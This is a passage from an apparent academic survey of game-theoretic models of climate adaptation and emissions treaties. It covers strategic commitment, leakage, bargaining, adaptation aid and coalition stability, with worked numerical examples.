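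The incentive is weaker than in the running example, where countries choose adaptation and emissions at the same time. Suppose that a new technology halves A's cost of cutting emissions. B emits more once A cuts more, so A's payoff rises by only 0.066, compared with 0.093 if B's emissions stayed the same. A would therefore pay less for the technology than if B did not respond. B gains 0.147 from A's technology, but A has no reason to count that gain.

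Heuson and colleagues asked what happens when countries can commit themselves to small emissions cuts in two ways, by neglecting technology such as power grids and by building adaptation such as sea walls. The second commitment might add little, since a neglected grid already convinces others that a country will make few cuts. Their model has three stages. Countries first invest in technology, because grids and similar infrastructure take years to build. They then choose adaptation and emissions cuts, in either order.

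The two effects reinforce each other if the countries are similar enough. In both sequences countries invest too little in technology, and they invest even less when adaptation comes before emissions cuts. A country that will be well protected plans to make fewer cuts, so technology that makes cuts cheaper is worth less to it. The countries end up with more adaptation, less clean technology and fewer cuts. If they are very unequal, adapting first can either raise or lower investment.

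Heuson and colleagues conclude that countries should avoid a "rush to adaptation" and, where possible, decide on emissions first. They admit that this would be difficult, since no international process sets the order. They also suggest funding adaptation and emissions cuts together, as the Green Climate Fund does. This United Nations fund for developing countries must balance its spending between the two.

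The case for delaying adaptation is weak if the effect is as small as in the example, where deciding on emissions first raises each payoff by 0.011 and being able to adapt is worth 0.194. A delay that forfeited even a tenth of the benefits of adaptation would do more harm than the strategic behaviour it prevented. Joint funding avoids this problem because it does not require a delay.

Elections are another way for a country to commit itself. Voters may choose a government that cares less about the climate than they do, so that other countries expect it to make fewer cuts. Economists call this strategic delegation. Heuson (2013) treats countries' ability to protect themselves as a limit on it in *Self-protection as a limit to strategic delegation*.

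### When only some countries cooperate

With two countries, either both cooperate or neither does. *Adaptation to Climate Change* extends the analysis to any number of identical countries, some of which jointly choose their adaptation and emissions while the rest act alone. The model takes the size of the cooperating group as given and does not cover whether its members would want to stay.

If all countries choose adaptation and emissions at the same time, members and outsiders adapt equally. Outsiders cut emissions less and have lower costs, which is ordinary free-riding. If countries choose adaptation first, both groups adapt more and have higher total costs than if they made both choices at once, and members cut emissions less.

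When adaptation comes first, the members also adapt more than the outsiders. Members have a stronger incentive to over-build because they count the benefit that outsiders' extra cuts bring to the whole group. The paper states this result without exception, but its formulas give members and outsiders equal adaptation when there is only one outsider.

Cooperating countries may even make smaller cuts than outsiders when outsiders are in the majority and both cuts and protection are cheap compared with the damage. Members still bear higher costs than outsiders, so a group that over-builds protection to shift the burden still faces free-riding. Some of these results change if the members choose first and the outsiders respond. For example, when adaptation is chosen before emissions, the members then adapt less than the outsiders.

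The model uses the same kind of damage function as the running example, so countries always offset part of each other's cuts. It also requires cuts to be expensive enough that no country wants to eliminate its emissions. This condition becomes stricter as the number of countries grows. With ten countries and equal cost coefficients for damage and adaptation, the coefficient for cutting emissions must be more than ten times as large. The paper's conclusion that prior adaptation raises total costs therefore holds within a particular family of models, though one that covers many group sizes.

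### Crowding out when damage is uncertain

The models above treat climate damage as known. According to Heuson and colleagues, Auerswald and colleagues (2011) also let countries adapt first, in a study of how attitudes to risk affect climate policy. These attitudes can change how strongly one country responds to another's cuts.

Suppose B does not know how severe its climate damage will be and dislikes the risk. When A cuts emissions, B faces less expected damage and can save money on its own cuts, so it is in effect richer. People generally mind a given risk less when they are richer, which economists call decreasing absolute risk aversion. B may therefore accept more climate risk than before and reduce its own cuts by more than A has added, so that A's cut raises total emissions. This cannot happen in the models without uncertainty, where leakage cancels only part of a cut.

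The same mechanism can make prior adaptation lower world emissions instead of raising them. If A builds a wall and cuts emissions less, B is in effect poorer and more cautious, so it may add more cuts than A has dropped, at its own expense. But not every country can respond this strongly, and if two identical countries both build walls before choosing emissions, world emissions still rise.

The reversal happens only if a country's attitude to risk changes a great deal with its wealth, and another country's climate policy seems unlikely to change most countries' wealth enough for that. It is more plausible that uncertainty can make leakage worse and so strengthen the incentive to build early.

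### Which real measures could work as commitments

An adaptation measure can work as a commitment only if it is hard to reverse, visible to other governments and early enough to affect their decisions. It must also reduce the harm from further emissions, not just the harm from warming that has already happened.

Dikes and sea walls come closest to meeting these conditions because they last for decades, anyone can see them, and they cost little to keep once built. *Adaptation to Climate Change* uses dikes as its example of prior adaptation. Bridges and railways designed for hotter summers share these traits. Moving a town away from the coast may be an even stronger commitment, because a later government is unlikely to move it back.

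Even a sea wall reduces the harm from further emissions only up to its design height. If the sea may rise above that height, the next few centimetres can matter more to the country than they did before it built the wall, which could give it a reason to cut emissions.

Other measures are easier to change. The same paper treats drought-resistant crops as a measure countries choose at the same time as their emissions, and farmers can switch seeds between seasons. Early-warning systems and disaster relief can also expand or shrink as the climate changes. According to Breton and Sbragia, measures that repair damage after it occurs come too late to have any strategic effect. National adaptation plans are visible and made early, but they commit nobody until a government has spent the money.

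The order of events is also less clear than in the models. Heuson and colleagues point out that adaptation and emissions cuts have no natural order, since adaptation includes many different measures. Countries choose their emissions every year while they continue to build protection. A sea wall finished in 2030 comes before the emissions of 2040 but after those of 2020. It can influence only decisions not yet made, and other countries may already have committed to much of their later emissions by building power plants and grids.

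A government that builds a flood wall only to keep a city dry also weakens its own reason to cut emissions. The claim that a government over-builds strategically is stronger, because it requires the government to foresee how other countries will respond and to spend more on protection as a result. None of these theoretical papers shows that a government has done this.

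## Models with unequal countries: bargaining position and leadership

A country with good sea walls loses less if climate talks fail. A country's disagreement outcome is what it would get without a deal, and a government that considers only its own payoff will not sign a treaty that leaves it with less. Adaptation therefore affects what countries can demand of each other, even if no country adapted for that purpose.

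When both countries in the running example can adapt, each has a little less to lose if talks fail, but neither gains an advantage over the other. The result is very different when only one can adapt.

### When only one country can adapt

Suppose A can adapt at the standard cost and B cannot adapt at all, perhaps because it cannot borrow the money. Without a deal, A emits 0.714 and B emits 0.429. A gets 0.592 and B gets 0.020, whereas each got 0.25 when neither could adapt. B loses both because A's higher emissions do it more damage and because it cuts its own emissions to limit that damage. These figures and the worked numbers below are this text's own calculations.

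The emissions that maximise the sum of the payoffs are 0.4 for each country, or 0.8 in total. A would then get 0.48, which is less than it gets without a deal, so it refuses unless B pays it at least 0.112. B would get 0.32 before any payment and could pay up to 0.300 without being worse off than it would be without a deal. Economists often assume that two equally skilled bargainers split the gain from a deal equally, which here means that B pays A 0.206.

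| Who can adapt | No deal (A, B) | Joint optimum before payments (A, B) | Total gain from cooperating | After an equal split (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333, 0.333 |
| Only A | 0.592, 0.020 | 0.48, 0.32 | 0.188 | 0.686, 0.114 |
| Both | 0.444, 0.444 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Even if B negotiated well enough to pay only the minimum, it would end up with 0.208, less than the 0.25 it got with no treaty before A could adapt.

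B can also compensate A with emissions cuts instead of money. If A emitted 0.56 and B 0.25, A's payoff would be 0.642 and B's 0.109, and both would be better off than without a deal. Total emissions would be 0.81, almost as low as at the joint optimum, but B, which suffers more from climate change, would make most of the cuts.

The total gain from cooperating rises from 0.167 to 0.188, even though A now has less interest in the climate. The gain from reducing total emissions falls from 0.167 to 0.147, but without a deal the two countries now also divide the cuts inefficiently. At the margin, B loses production worth 1.143 per unit of emissions cut, while A would lose only 0.571. Both have the same benefit function, so dividing the same total cuts evenly would save 0.041, which more than makes up for the fall.

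This depends on how well A can protect itself. If adaptation cost A more than about 3.3 times as much as in the example, the total gain would be slightly smaller than without adaptation. If adaptation cost A nothing, the total gain would double to 0.333, and A would have no reason of its own to cut emissions. The two countries would gain a lot from a treaty, but only if B could pay for it.

### Countries that cut first

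A country can also cut its emissions without waiting for a treaty. This rarely benefits the country when there is leakage, because others respond by emitting more. *Adaptation to climate change can support unilateral emission reductions* (Eisenack and Kähler, 2016) models two countries that can both adapt, where one acts before the other. If the follower's reaction function slopes up, so that it emits less when the leader does, the leader chooses lower emissions and less adaptation than if both acted at the same time. Total emissions fall, and both countries are better off.

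The earlier example with straight-line damage has this property. If A goes first, its best choice is the cut from 0.5 to 0.2 described there, and B responds by cutting to 0.4. A's payoff rises by 0.05 and B's by 0.33, more than six times as much. Each country would rather go second, but if both wait, neither gains.

Acting first has the opposite effect under the running example's damage function, where reaction functions slope down. A would raise its emissions from 0.667 to 0.724, knowing that B would cut its own to 0.655. A's payoff would rise from 0.444 to 0.448 and B's would fall to 0.405.

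Eisenack and Kähler also let the countries decide who moves first. According to their 2012 working paper, *Unilateral emission reductions can lead to Pareto improvements*, a country with an upward-sloping reaction function becomes the follower. The table shows why this could happen when A has the running example's damage function and B has the straight-line one.

| Order of choice | Total emissions | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
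|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.25 | 0.512 | −0.676 |
| A first | 1.154 | 0.519 | −0.611 |
| B first | 1.333 | 0.444 | −0.667 |

Both countries prefer A to go first, so neither has a reason to wait. In his doctoral thesis, *Environmental agreements*, Kähler (2017) describes such followers as acting "quasi-cooperatively", although they still pursue only their own interest.

The leader's cut has to be hard to undo. When both countries have straight-line damage, A would like to raise its emissions from 0.2 to 0.467 once B has cut. Closing coal plants would therefore be a better commitment than announcing a target. B must also still be free to adjust its protection, or it would not respond. Leadership achieves much less than cooperation, which would bring each country a payoff of 0 with straight-line damage.

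Breton and Sbragia, and Ebert and Welsch, think leakage is the normal case. If they are right, a self-interested country has no strategic reason to lead with cuts.

### Unequal adaptation and treaty membership

With more than two countries, the outcome for a country that refuses to join a treaty depends on what the others do without it. Lazkano, Marrouch and Nkuiya (2016), in *Adaptation to climate change: how does heterogeneity in adaptation costs affect climate coalitions?*, model countries that are identical except that some can adapt cheaply and others cannot. Countries with cheap adaptation protect themselves more whether or not they join. Among countries with the same adaptation costs, treaty members always emit less than outsiders, so adaptation does not stop a treaty from reducing its members' emissions.

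When damage rises linearly with emissions, cheaper adaptation raises world emissions in their model, whether it narrows or widens the gap in adaptation costs between countries. They report that narrowing the gap raises emissions, but they show this by lowering costs first for the high-cost countries and then for the low-cost ones. The second change widens the gap, and emissions still rise.

They also find that costs determine which countries raise their emissions when others cut (leakage), but part of this result appears to contain a sign error. When damage is linear, they give the slope of the reaction function as 1/(βc − 1), where β is how fast the marginal benefit of emitting falls and c is the cost coefficient of adaptation. They take βc to be less than 1, which makes the slope negative and gives leakage. But at a true maximum βc must be greater than 1, so the slope is positive and the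 countries match each other's cuts.

The same problem affects their claim that, with curved damage, countries with very cheap adaptation show leakage. The corrected result is that, at a given level of world emissions, countries with cheap adaptation match cuts made elsewhere, while countries with expensive adaptation partly offset them. Help with adaptation could therefore turn a country that offsets other countries' cuts into one that matches them, although it would also lead that country to emit more.

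In the 2014 version of the paper, cost differences do not change the incentive to join a treaty when there is no leakage, and may strengthen it when there is. In the published article, large treaties are also possible in numerical examples with curved damage, but these examples are sensitive to the chosen parameters. The membership results depend on which countries show leakage, so they need to be read with the sign problem in mind. They at least suggest that unequal adaptation costs need not prevent cooperation.

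In *Climate Change Adaptation and International Mitigation Agreements with Heterogeneous Countries*, Li and Rus (2019) model countries that differ in the benefits and costs of both emissions cuts and adaptation. They find that differences in exposure to climate damage discourage cooperation, but that better adaptation in highly exposed countries can encourage it.

The two-country example shows how this can happen. When only A can adapt, a treaty that maximises the joint payoff without side payments gives A 0.48, less than the 0.592 it gets without a treaty, so A stays out. If B can adapt too, such a treaty gives each country 0.5, compared with 0.444 without one, so both want to join. B needs a treaty less once it can adapt, but the required cuts are also less one-sided. World emissions under this treaty are 1, compared with 1.143 when only A can adapt and there is no treaty.

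Li and Rus also recommend that treaty members share adaptation technology with one another. This would give outsiders a reason to join and reduce free-riding on the technology among members. Members can free-ride because, once one of them is better protected, the joint optimum allows all of them to emit more. In the two-country example, A's protection lets B emit 0.4 instead of 0.333. But B also suffers more damage, and its payoff before any side payment falls slightly, from 0.333 to 0.320, so a country that is still exposed can gain nothing from free-riding.

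Sharing technology would mostly attract countries that lack it. In the example, B already has every reason to join, while A, which has the technology, refuses. New technology that members develop together might be more useful, since it could also benefit countries that are already well protected.

### Why a country might pay for another's adaptation

If better protection for exposed countries can make a treaty possible, rich countries might be expected to pay for it. Winkler (2023), in *On the Relationship between Adaptation and Mitigation*, examines whether this would be in their interest. In his model, a rich country called North can pay for adaptation in a poor country called South, which cannot afford it. Both then choose their emissions independently. One more dollar of aid, a, changes North's payoff by

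−D'_N(E)·de_S/da − 1.

The first term is the damage North avoids if South's emissions, e_S, fall, and the second is the dollar it spends on aid. The effect through North's own emissions is zero for the same reason as in the previous section. If South emits more after receiving aid, North suffers more climate damage on top of the money it spent. A self-interested North therefore gives aid only if the aid leads South to cut emissions enough for the avoided damage to cover the cost.

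Ordinary adaptation fails this test because it raises the recipient's emissions. The aid works for North only if it reduces South's marginal benefit from emitting by more than it reduces South's marginal damage. In practice, the project must also make it cheaper for South to cut emissions. Winkler suggests that a large dam might qualify because it protects against floods and droughts and also supplies hydropower. Hardier crops probably have little effect on the cost of cutting emissions, and air-conditioning may raise emissions further by increasing energy demand.

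This condition is hard to meet. Suppose that in the running example A pays for a dam that lets B adapt at the standard cost. With Winkler's form of the benefit function, the hydropower would have to halve the emissions B needs for full economic output just to keep B's emissions from rising. A would get a return on its spending only if the hydropower cut those needed emissions by more than half.

Winkler finds that the condition still holds after several changes to the model. North might gain other benefits, such as equipment sales to South or reduced migration, but South's emissions must still fall unless these benefits cover the whole cost. If the countries choose emissions repeatedly over many years, South's emissions may rise in some years as long as they fall in others and North gains overall.

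Altruism lowers the return that North requires. Winkler sees no evidence that altruism is strong enough for rich countries to pay for adaptation unconditionally. He also cites Schenker and Stephan, who found that aid can improve the prices at which the donor trades, but that this benefit would justify far less aid than rich countries have promised. This may help explain why the Green Climate Fund, which had commitments of $11.4 billion in 2023, has struggled to raise money.

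Winkler describes one of the more hopeful models, by Sakamoto and colleagues (2020), in which climate damage reduces the labour available for producing carbon-free energy. Protecting people in the poor country from this damage therefore also makes clean energy cheaper, and both countries can gain. Winkler accepts that this can happen but considers such projects the exception.

### Adaptation aid as a bargaining instrument

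A donor could instead make its aid depend on a promise to cut emissions. The argument is that the recipient can gain much more from protection than the donor loses by helping. In the running example, if A shares its adaptation technology with B and B pays for its own protection, the combined payoff without a treaty rises from 0.612 to 0.889. B gains 0.424, while A loses 0.148 because B's emissions rise from 0.429 to 0.667.

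A promise by B to cut emissions could turn A's loss into a gain. If A then emitted 0.68 and B 0.32, A would get 0.648 and B 0.288. Both would do better than under the earlier deal, in which B compensated A only with emissions cuts. B would not need to pay A any money, which matters if B could not afford to adapt.

However, B has to keep its promise after receiving the technology. If it does not and cooperation breaks down, both countries get 0.444. B prefers this outcome to the deal, while A is worse off than if it had never helped. Winkler leaves such bargains out of his model because no international body can enforce them. A donor could reduce the risk by paying in instalments or funding measures that need continuing support, such as forecasting services, insurance or maintenance. Sea walls would be a poor choice because the donor cannot take them back.

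Aid also improves the recipient's disagreement outcome. Once B can adapt, it gets 0.444 instead of 0.020 if talks fail, so it no longer needs to pay A for a treaty. A's payoff under an equal split falls from 0.686 to 0.5. A donor that cares only about its own payoff would therefore rather keep its advantage, even though aid would make a treaty without payments possible.

Winkler proposes combining adaptation with emissions cuts in a single project, for example by building flood defences together with a solar plant. This avoids the enforcement problem if the clean technology makes lower emissions the recipient's own best choice. But the solar plant alone may be enough to achieve this. A donor interested only in emissions would then do better to pay for just the plant, unless the recipient would refuse it without the flood defences.

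It also seems unfair to make adaptation aid to poor countries depend on further concessions from them, because they suffer from warming that rich countries' past emissions helped cause. The model has the exposed country paying the protected one because it ignores responsibility for past emissions. In actual climate negotiations, countries discuss payments in the other direction.

For very poor countries, the strategic arguments may matter little. Many emit so little that neither the extra emissions caused by adaptation aid nor the cuts they could offer in return would noticeably change the climate. The case for helping them has to rest mainly on the harm adaptation prevents. Bargaining over aid matters more for large developing economies, whose emissions are big enough for a donor to care about.

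## Treaty models in which only emissions are negotiated

A treaty can limit emissions and let each country decide how to protect itself from climate damage. Since nobody can enforce such a treaty, it lasts only if its members gain from belonging. Economists took their test of whether a treaty will last from the study of cartels. When oil producers agree to limit output, the price rises, and a producer outside the agreement can sell at the higher price without limiting its own output. Similarly, countries outside a climate treaty benefit from its members' emissions cuts without making cuts themselves.

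The standard model has two stages. Each of N identical countries first decides whether to join. The n members then choose the emissions that maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider maximises its own. The treaty's members form a stable coalition if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining:

payoff of a member when there are n ≥ payoff of an outsider when there are n − 1

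payoff of an outsider when there are n ≥ payoff of a member when there are n + 1.

A country considering leaving the treaty expects the other members to stay and choose new emissions levels for their smaller group. The model allows only one treaty, which any country may join. Bayramoglu and colleagues defend this by saying that every international environmental treaty they know of has open membership.

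In most of the models below, countries choose adaptation at the same time as their emissions or afterwards. In these models, members and outsiders adapt equally, and leaving adaptation out of the treaty makes no difference.

### Why only three countries sign

Suppose first that countries cannot adapt and that damage rises in a straight line with emissions. Each unit of emissions cut is then always worth the same to a country. Suppose also that the cost of cutting grows with the square of the cut. With suitable units, country i's payoff, compared with a world in which nobody cuts, is

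2Q − q_i²,

where q_i is its own cut and Q is the total of all cuts. A country acting alone therefore cuts 1, while a treaty member, which counts the benefit to all n members, cuts n.

A member that leaves cuts 1 instead of n and saves n² − 1. But the total of all cuts falls by more than its own reduction. The n − 1 countries that remain now act for one country fewer, so each of them cuts one unit less. The total falls by 2(n − 1), which costs the leaver 4(n − 1). It stays only if

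n² − 1 ≤ 4(n − 1), or n² − 4n + 3 ≤ 0.

The left-hand side of the last inequality equals (n − 1)(n − 3), so the condition fails with more than three members. The table shows the payoffs in a world of ten countries. These payoffs and the other worked examples in this section were calculated for this report.

| Treaty members | Cut by each member | Total cuts | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Payoff of a member that leaves |
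|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 19 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 23 | 31 | 23 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 28 | 43 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | – | 163 |

In a treaty of three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving, and the model assumes that it stays. A treaty of two is also stable, but adding a third member leaves nobody worse off. When all ten countries belong, each gets more than five times what it would get without a treaty, but any one of them could raise its payoff to 163 by leaving.

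The stability condition does not depend on the number of countries, N, so the stable treaty has three members even in a world of a hundred countries. Three members out of ten achieve 12% of the gains from full cooperation, while three out of a hundred achieve 0.1%. If damage accelerates with emissions, leakage makes cooperation even harder, and Bayramoglu and colleagues find that at most two countries sign.

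Making climate change less harmful does not enlarge the treaty in this model. Suppose every country has a fixed level of protection that halves the harm from each tonne of emissions. Countries then halve their cuts, and every payoff in the table falls to a quarter of its previous value. The benefits of leaving and of staying shrink in the same proportion, so three countries still sign. Adaptation can enlarge the treaty only if it changes how countries respond to one another's cuts.

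### The paradox of cooperation

Treaties can be much larger if the members choose their emissions first and the outsiders respond. Barrett (1994) studied this case in a model without adaptation. When there is leakage, members who move first can leave some of their cuts to outsiders. This makes membership less burdensome, and even a treaty of all countries can be stable. But Barrett found that large treaties are stable only when full cooperation would bring little benefit, which he called the paradox of cooperation.

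The paradox still holds when countries can also adapt. In *The efficacy of international environmental agreements when adaptation matters*, Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2021) simulated a hundred identical countries with leakage and varied the cost of cutting emissions. The table shows gains as percentages of the total payoff without a treaty.

| Cost of cutting emissions | Stable members if all choose at once | Stable members if members choose first | Possible gain from full cooperation | Gain achieved if members choose first |
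|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 3 | 136% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 13% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.98% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 | 46 | 0.01% | under 0.005% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 100 | under 0.005% | under 0.005% |

A "treaty" with one signatory means there is no treaty. When cuts are very cheap, countries acting alone make nearly all the cuts worth making, so a treaty adds almost nothing. Cooperation could more than double the total payoff when cuts are expensive, but only three of the hundred countries sign.

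### How matching can hold a larger treaty together

Some economists have found that adaptation improves the prospects for a treaty, and Borrero and Rubio describe two early examples. Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri (2011) assumed linear damage and let treaty members choose before non-members. In their numerical example, the stable treaty was larger when adaptation was better at reducing the harm from each tonne. Benchekroun, Marrouch and Ray Chaudhuri assumed accelerating damage, with leakage, and found that more efficient adaptation weakens the incentive to free-ride on a treaty that includes all countries. Borrero and Rubio point out, however, that they did not establish whether such a treaty could be stable.

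Bayramoglu and colleagues give the most general argument, which applies when υ is negative and countries match one another's cuts. Outsiders then cut more as the treaty grows, and each new member raises the joint payoff of the enlarged group. Under leakage, outsiders instead offset part of what a growing treaty achieves, and a small treaty with many outsiders may not raise its members' joint payoff.

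Matching does not end free-riding. Outsiders still cut less than members and benefit whenever another country joins. But if a member leaves and emits more, the others respond by emitting more too, so it can lose far more by leaving than in the three-country example.

An example with ten countries shows how this can sustain a full treaty. Each country has the usual benefit from production, e_i(2 − e_i), damage of (0.195 − a_i)E and adaptation costs of 26a_i². Without climate damage, a country's payoff would be 1.

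| Situation | Adaptation per country | Total emissions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0.192 | 9.99 | 0.0116 |
| All ten are members | 0.125 | 6.50 | 0.0163 |
| One country leaves | 0.182 | 9.48 | 0.0155 for the leaver, 0.0123 for the others |

The full treaty is stable because a single departure undoes 85% of the treaty's emissions cuts, compared with only 20% in the example without adaptation. The nine remaining countries are only matching the leaver's higher emissions, not trying to punish it.

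The treaty reduces emissions by about a third but raises each country's payoff by only 0.0047, less than half a percent of the payoff the country would have without climate damage. If no country could adapt, full cooperation would raise each payoff by 0.77, but a full treaty would not be stable. Adaptation makes the treaty possible partly because it removes almost all that countries could gain from cooperating.

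The example also shows that climate damage is a poor measure of a treaty's success. Damage per country rises from 0.03 without the treaty to 0.455 with it, because countries spend less than half as much on protection. Borrero and Rubio prove that a treaty can increase damage in this way when protection is very effective. Countries are still better off with the treaty, because they save more on protection than they lose from the extra damage and reduced production.

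A smaller treaty of three countries is stable in the same example. If countries expect only a few others to sign, they may never reach the full treaty, even though everyone would prefer it.

Countries also have to match one another's cuts strongly before many will sign. Bayramoglu and colleagues ran 2,620 simulations of ten countries with linear damage. Countries matched one another's cuts in all of them, but all ten joined the treaty in only four. In the other 2,616, the stable treaty had three members, the same number as without adaptation. When there was leakage instead, weakening it did not reliably help, and in some simulations adaptation reduced the stable treaty from two countries to none.

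In these simulations, countries were always better off overall when they could adapt, even where treaties became smaller. However, adaptation always reduced the percentage gain from having a treaty, including in the cases where everyone joined. Bayramoglu and colleagues therefore have good reason to argue that adaptation need not ruin a treaty, but their results give much less reason to expect it to rescue a treaty that would otherwise fail.

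### Dikes or windmills

In *Dikes versus windmills*, Barrett (2020) obtained larger treaties from a simpler model, which Breton and Sbragia describe in their survey. Each country makes two yes-or-no choices, whether to cut its emissions and whether to adapt. Treaty members decide on their cuts first, then outsiders do, and then every country decides whether to adapt. Barrett chose the costs so that countries acting alone would all adapt and make no cuts, while under full cooperation they would all cut and not adapt.

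He found that a stable treaty never has fewer members than it would if adaptation were impossible, and may have more. An example with ten countries shows why. Suppose emitting is worth 2.4 to a country, and each country that emits does 1 unit of harm to every country, including itself. Without dikes, two members would together gain only 2 from each cut, so they would not cut. Three members would gain 3, so a treaty needs at least three members to achieve anything. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting, and this threat keeps all three in.

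Suppose that a dike costs 2 and halves the harm. Each cut is then worth only 0.5 to each country, so members gain from cutting only if there are at least five of them. The treaty therefore grows from three members to five, and the number of countries that emit falls from seven to five. If any member left, the treaty would collapse.

| Treaty of ten countries | Members | Payoff without a treaty | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider | Total gain from the treaty |
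|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dikes possible | 3 | −7.6 | −7.0 | −4.6 | 22.8 |
| Dikes possible | 5 | −4.6 | −4.5 | −2.1 | 13.0 |

The larger treaty produces less gain than the smaller one did, and its members barely benefit from it, but every country is still better off than in the world without dikes. All ten countries build dikes despite the treaty. If a dike cost 3 instead of 2, a treaty of five would still form, but no country would build a dike because the remaining emissions would be too low to justify the cost.

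The result depends on the all-or-nothing choices. If members could make slightly smaller cuts, they would respond to a departure by reducing their cuts a little instead of abandoning them, and the departing country would lose less by leaving. Breton and Sbragia note that it is hard to separate the effect of linear damage from that of letting members move first. Borrero and Rubio report that an earlier model by Barrett (2008) also improved the prospects for cooperation, but only slightly when the potential gains from cooperation were large.

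### How effective protection would have to be

Borrero and Rubio asked how much of the harm countries must be able to remove through adaptation before all of them will join a treaty. They used a linear damage function, (d − a_i)E, which produces matching, and capped the share of each tonne's harm that adaptation could remove. Countries in their model adapt before they choose emissions, but with this damage function the timing does not affect the outcome. They found the same result whether or not the treaty also covers adaptation.

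Breton and Sbragia report that with at least seven such countries, the largest stable treaty includes either all of them or only three. The full treaty is stable only if adaptation is effective enough. For a hundred countries, adaptation must be able to remove 99.96% of the harm from each tonne of emissions. Borrero and Rubio consider this level of effectiveness unrealistic.

The threshold is lower when there are fewer countries. In this report's calculation with the same model, it is about 95% for ten countries and 99% for twenty. An agreement among a few large emitters would therefore need less protection than a global treaty, but that protection would still have to remove nearly all the damage.

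These percentages belong to a particular damage function, and no single number of this kind applies to every model. But there is a general reason why matching strong enough for a full treaty is hard to obtain. In models with quadratic benefits and costs, cooperating countries have a finite best level of cuts only if

N²·(−υ) < −B''.

If −υ is larger than this allows, each further cut makes the next one more worthwhile for the group, and the countries would keep cutting until they had no emissions left. Matching must therefore stay below a limit that shrinks with the square of the number of countries, yet a full treaty needs matching close to that limit. By this report's calculation, the curvature parameter has to be within about 5% of the limit when there are ten countries, and within about 0.04% when there are a hundred. Even if a hundred countries do match one another's cuts, the parameter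 is very unlikely to fall in that range.

When treaty members move first, a full treaty is harder to reach under matching but easier under leakage. Finus and colleagues show that under matching, as with two countries, leadership brings larger cuts but benefits the followers most, which makes staying outside more attractive. In some of their simulations, all hundred countries join if everyone chooses at once, but only three join if the members lead.

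### Small gains and an exception

Even when matching leads all countries to sign, the treaty may gain little. Finus and colleagues simulated treaties among a hundred countries, with matching and the usual assumption about adaptation. When all hundred signed, full cooperation could raise the total payoff by at most 0.01%. In some other cases it could raise the total payoff by more than 170%, but only three countries signed, and they achieved a gain of about 0.2%.

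Such percentages depend on the starting point. In the ten-country example above, the full treaty raises payoffs by 40%, but only because payoffs without it are close to zero. Finus and colleagues' figures are still strong evidence against judging a treaty by the number of signatures. But they come from simulations, so they do not prove that no treaty can be both large and valuable.

Finus and colleagues found one exception to the paradox. Matching must be strong enough for all countries to join, and adaptation must increase the harm from an extra tonne of emissions (a positive D_Ea), which makes cuts and adaptation complements. Their abstract mentions only the second condition, but their tables show that it is not enough by itself. For example, when there is leakage, cuts and adaptation are complements, and all countries choose at once, full cooperation could bring a gain of 187%, but the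 stable treaty has two members and achieves 1.1% of that gain. Breton and Sbragia's survey wrongly describes the exception as a case of leakage with a negative D_Ea.

Where both conditions hold, the simulated gains exceed a million percent. These figures are a poor guide to real treaties, because the parameters in all six simulations with a full treaty put matching within 0.05% of the limit described above. Close to that limit, the best joint cuts become enormous, and so do the calculated gains. With the same parameters but a negative D_Ea, there is almost nothing to gain.

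A more plausible reason for adaptation and emissions cuts to be complements is that adaptation may work better when climate change is milder. A flood barrier may fail once the water rises too high, and can then make the flooding worse by trapping water on the wrong side. Hospitals cope better with a few heatstroke patients than with thousands, and fire crews can concentrate on a few forest fires more easily than on many. Furini and Bosello (2020), in *Accounting for adaptation and its effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, put this idea into a theoretical model with identical countries.

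In this model, adaptation becomes more effective as countries cut emissions. If this effect is strong enough, cuts and adaptation are complements, much as in the exception Ingham and colleagues found. The stable treaty again includes either three countries or all of them, and a full treaty brings large gains only when cuts and adaptation are complements.

However, the same effect also makes matching less likely. A country's cuts help others in two ways, by reducing their damage and by making their protection work better. Furini and Bosello point out that this strengthens the incentive to free-ride. That sea walls work better in a cooler world is therefore a reason to cut emissions, but it is not enough by itself to make countries sign a treaty.

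Finus and colleagues searched the empirical literature for evidence of complements and found only Yohe and Strzepek's study of flood risk along the Brahmaputra and Ganges. Most empirical studies of adaptation measure its costs and benefits but not how these change when emissions fall. The main reasons to doubt the exception are therefore the lack of evidence for it and the extreme parameters it needs.

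### Sanctions, repeated choices and other omissions

Breton and Sbragia list several things these treaty models leave out, including trade clauses, punishments, benefits reserved for members and concern for other countries. Some of these could matter more than adaptation. In the first ten-country example, a member of the full treaty gets 100 and could get 163 by leaving. A trade sanction that took at least 63 from any country that left would keep all ten in the treaty, provided the others were willing to impose it.

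Adaptation could make sanctions more effective. If fixed protection halved the harm from each tonne, the sanction would need to cost the leaver only about 16. When the only penalty for leaving is that others cut less, protection leaves the stable treaty at three members because it shrinks both the penalty and the gain from leaving. The cost of losing access to a market, however, need not shrink. But protection would also reduce the gain from full cooperation from 81 per country to about 20, so governments might be less willing to risk a trade dispute over the treaty.

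Repeated choices also change the outcome. Suppose that the ten countries without adaptation set their emissions every year and that the full treaty collapses permanently once any country breaks it. A country that cuts 1 instead of 10 gains 81 in the first year, while the others still keep to the treaty, but loses 81 in every later year. Keeping to the treaty pays if the country gives each year's payoff at least half the weight of the previous year's, which is not a demanding condition. However, the threat of collapse is not fully convincing, because a collapse would also cost each of the other nine countries 81 a year, and they might prefer to forgive the offender.

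In the two-country example used throughout, adaptation makes almost no difference to this calculation, because it reduces both the harm from the treaty's collapse and the profit from breaking it. Each country must give next year's payoff at least 47.1% of the weight of this year's without adaptation, and at least 47.4% with it.

The models also leave out delays. Breton and Sbragia note that adaptation usually brings benefits fairly soon, while those of emissions cuts arrive much later, and that protection wears out and must be renewed. A country that leaves a treaty might therefore enjoy the savings for years before it notices any extra warming, which would make leaving more tempting than in a single-period model.

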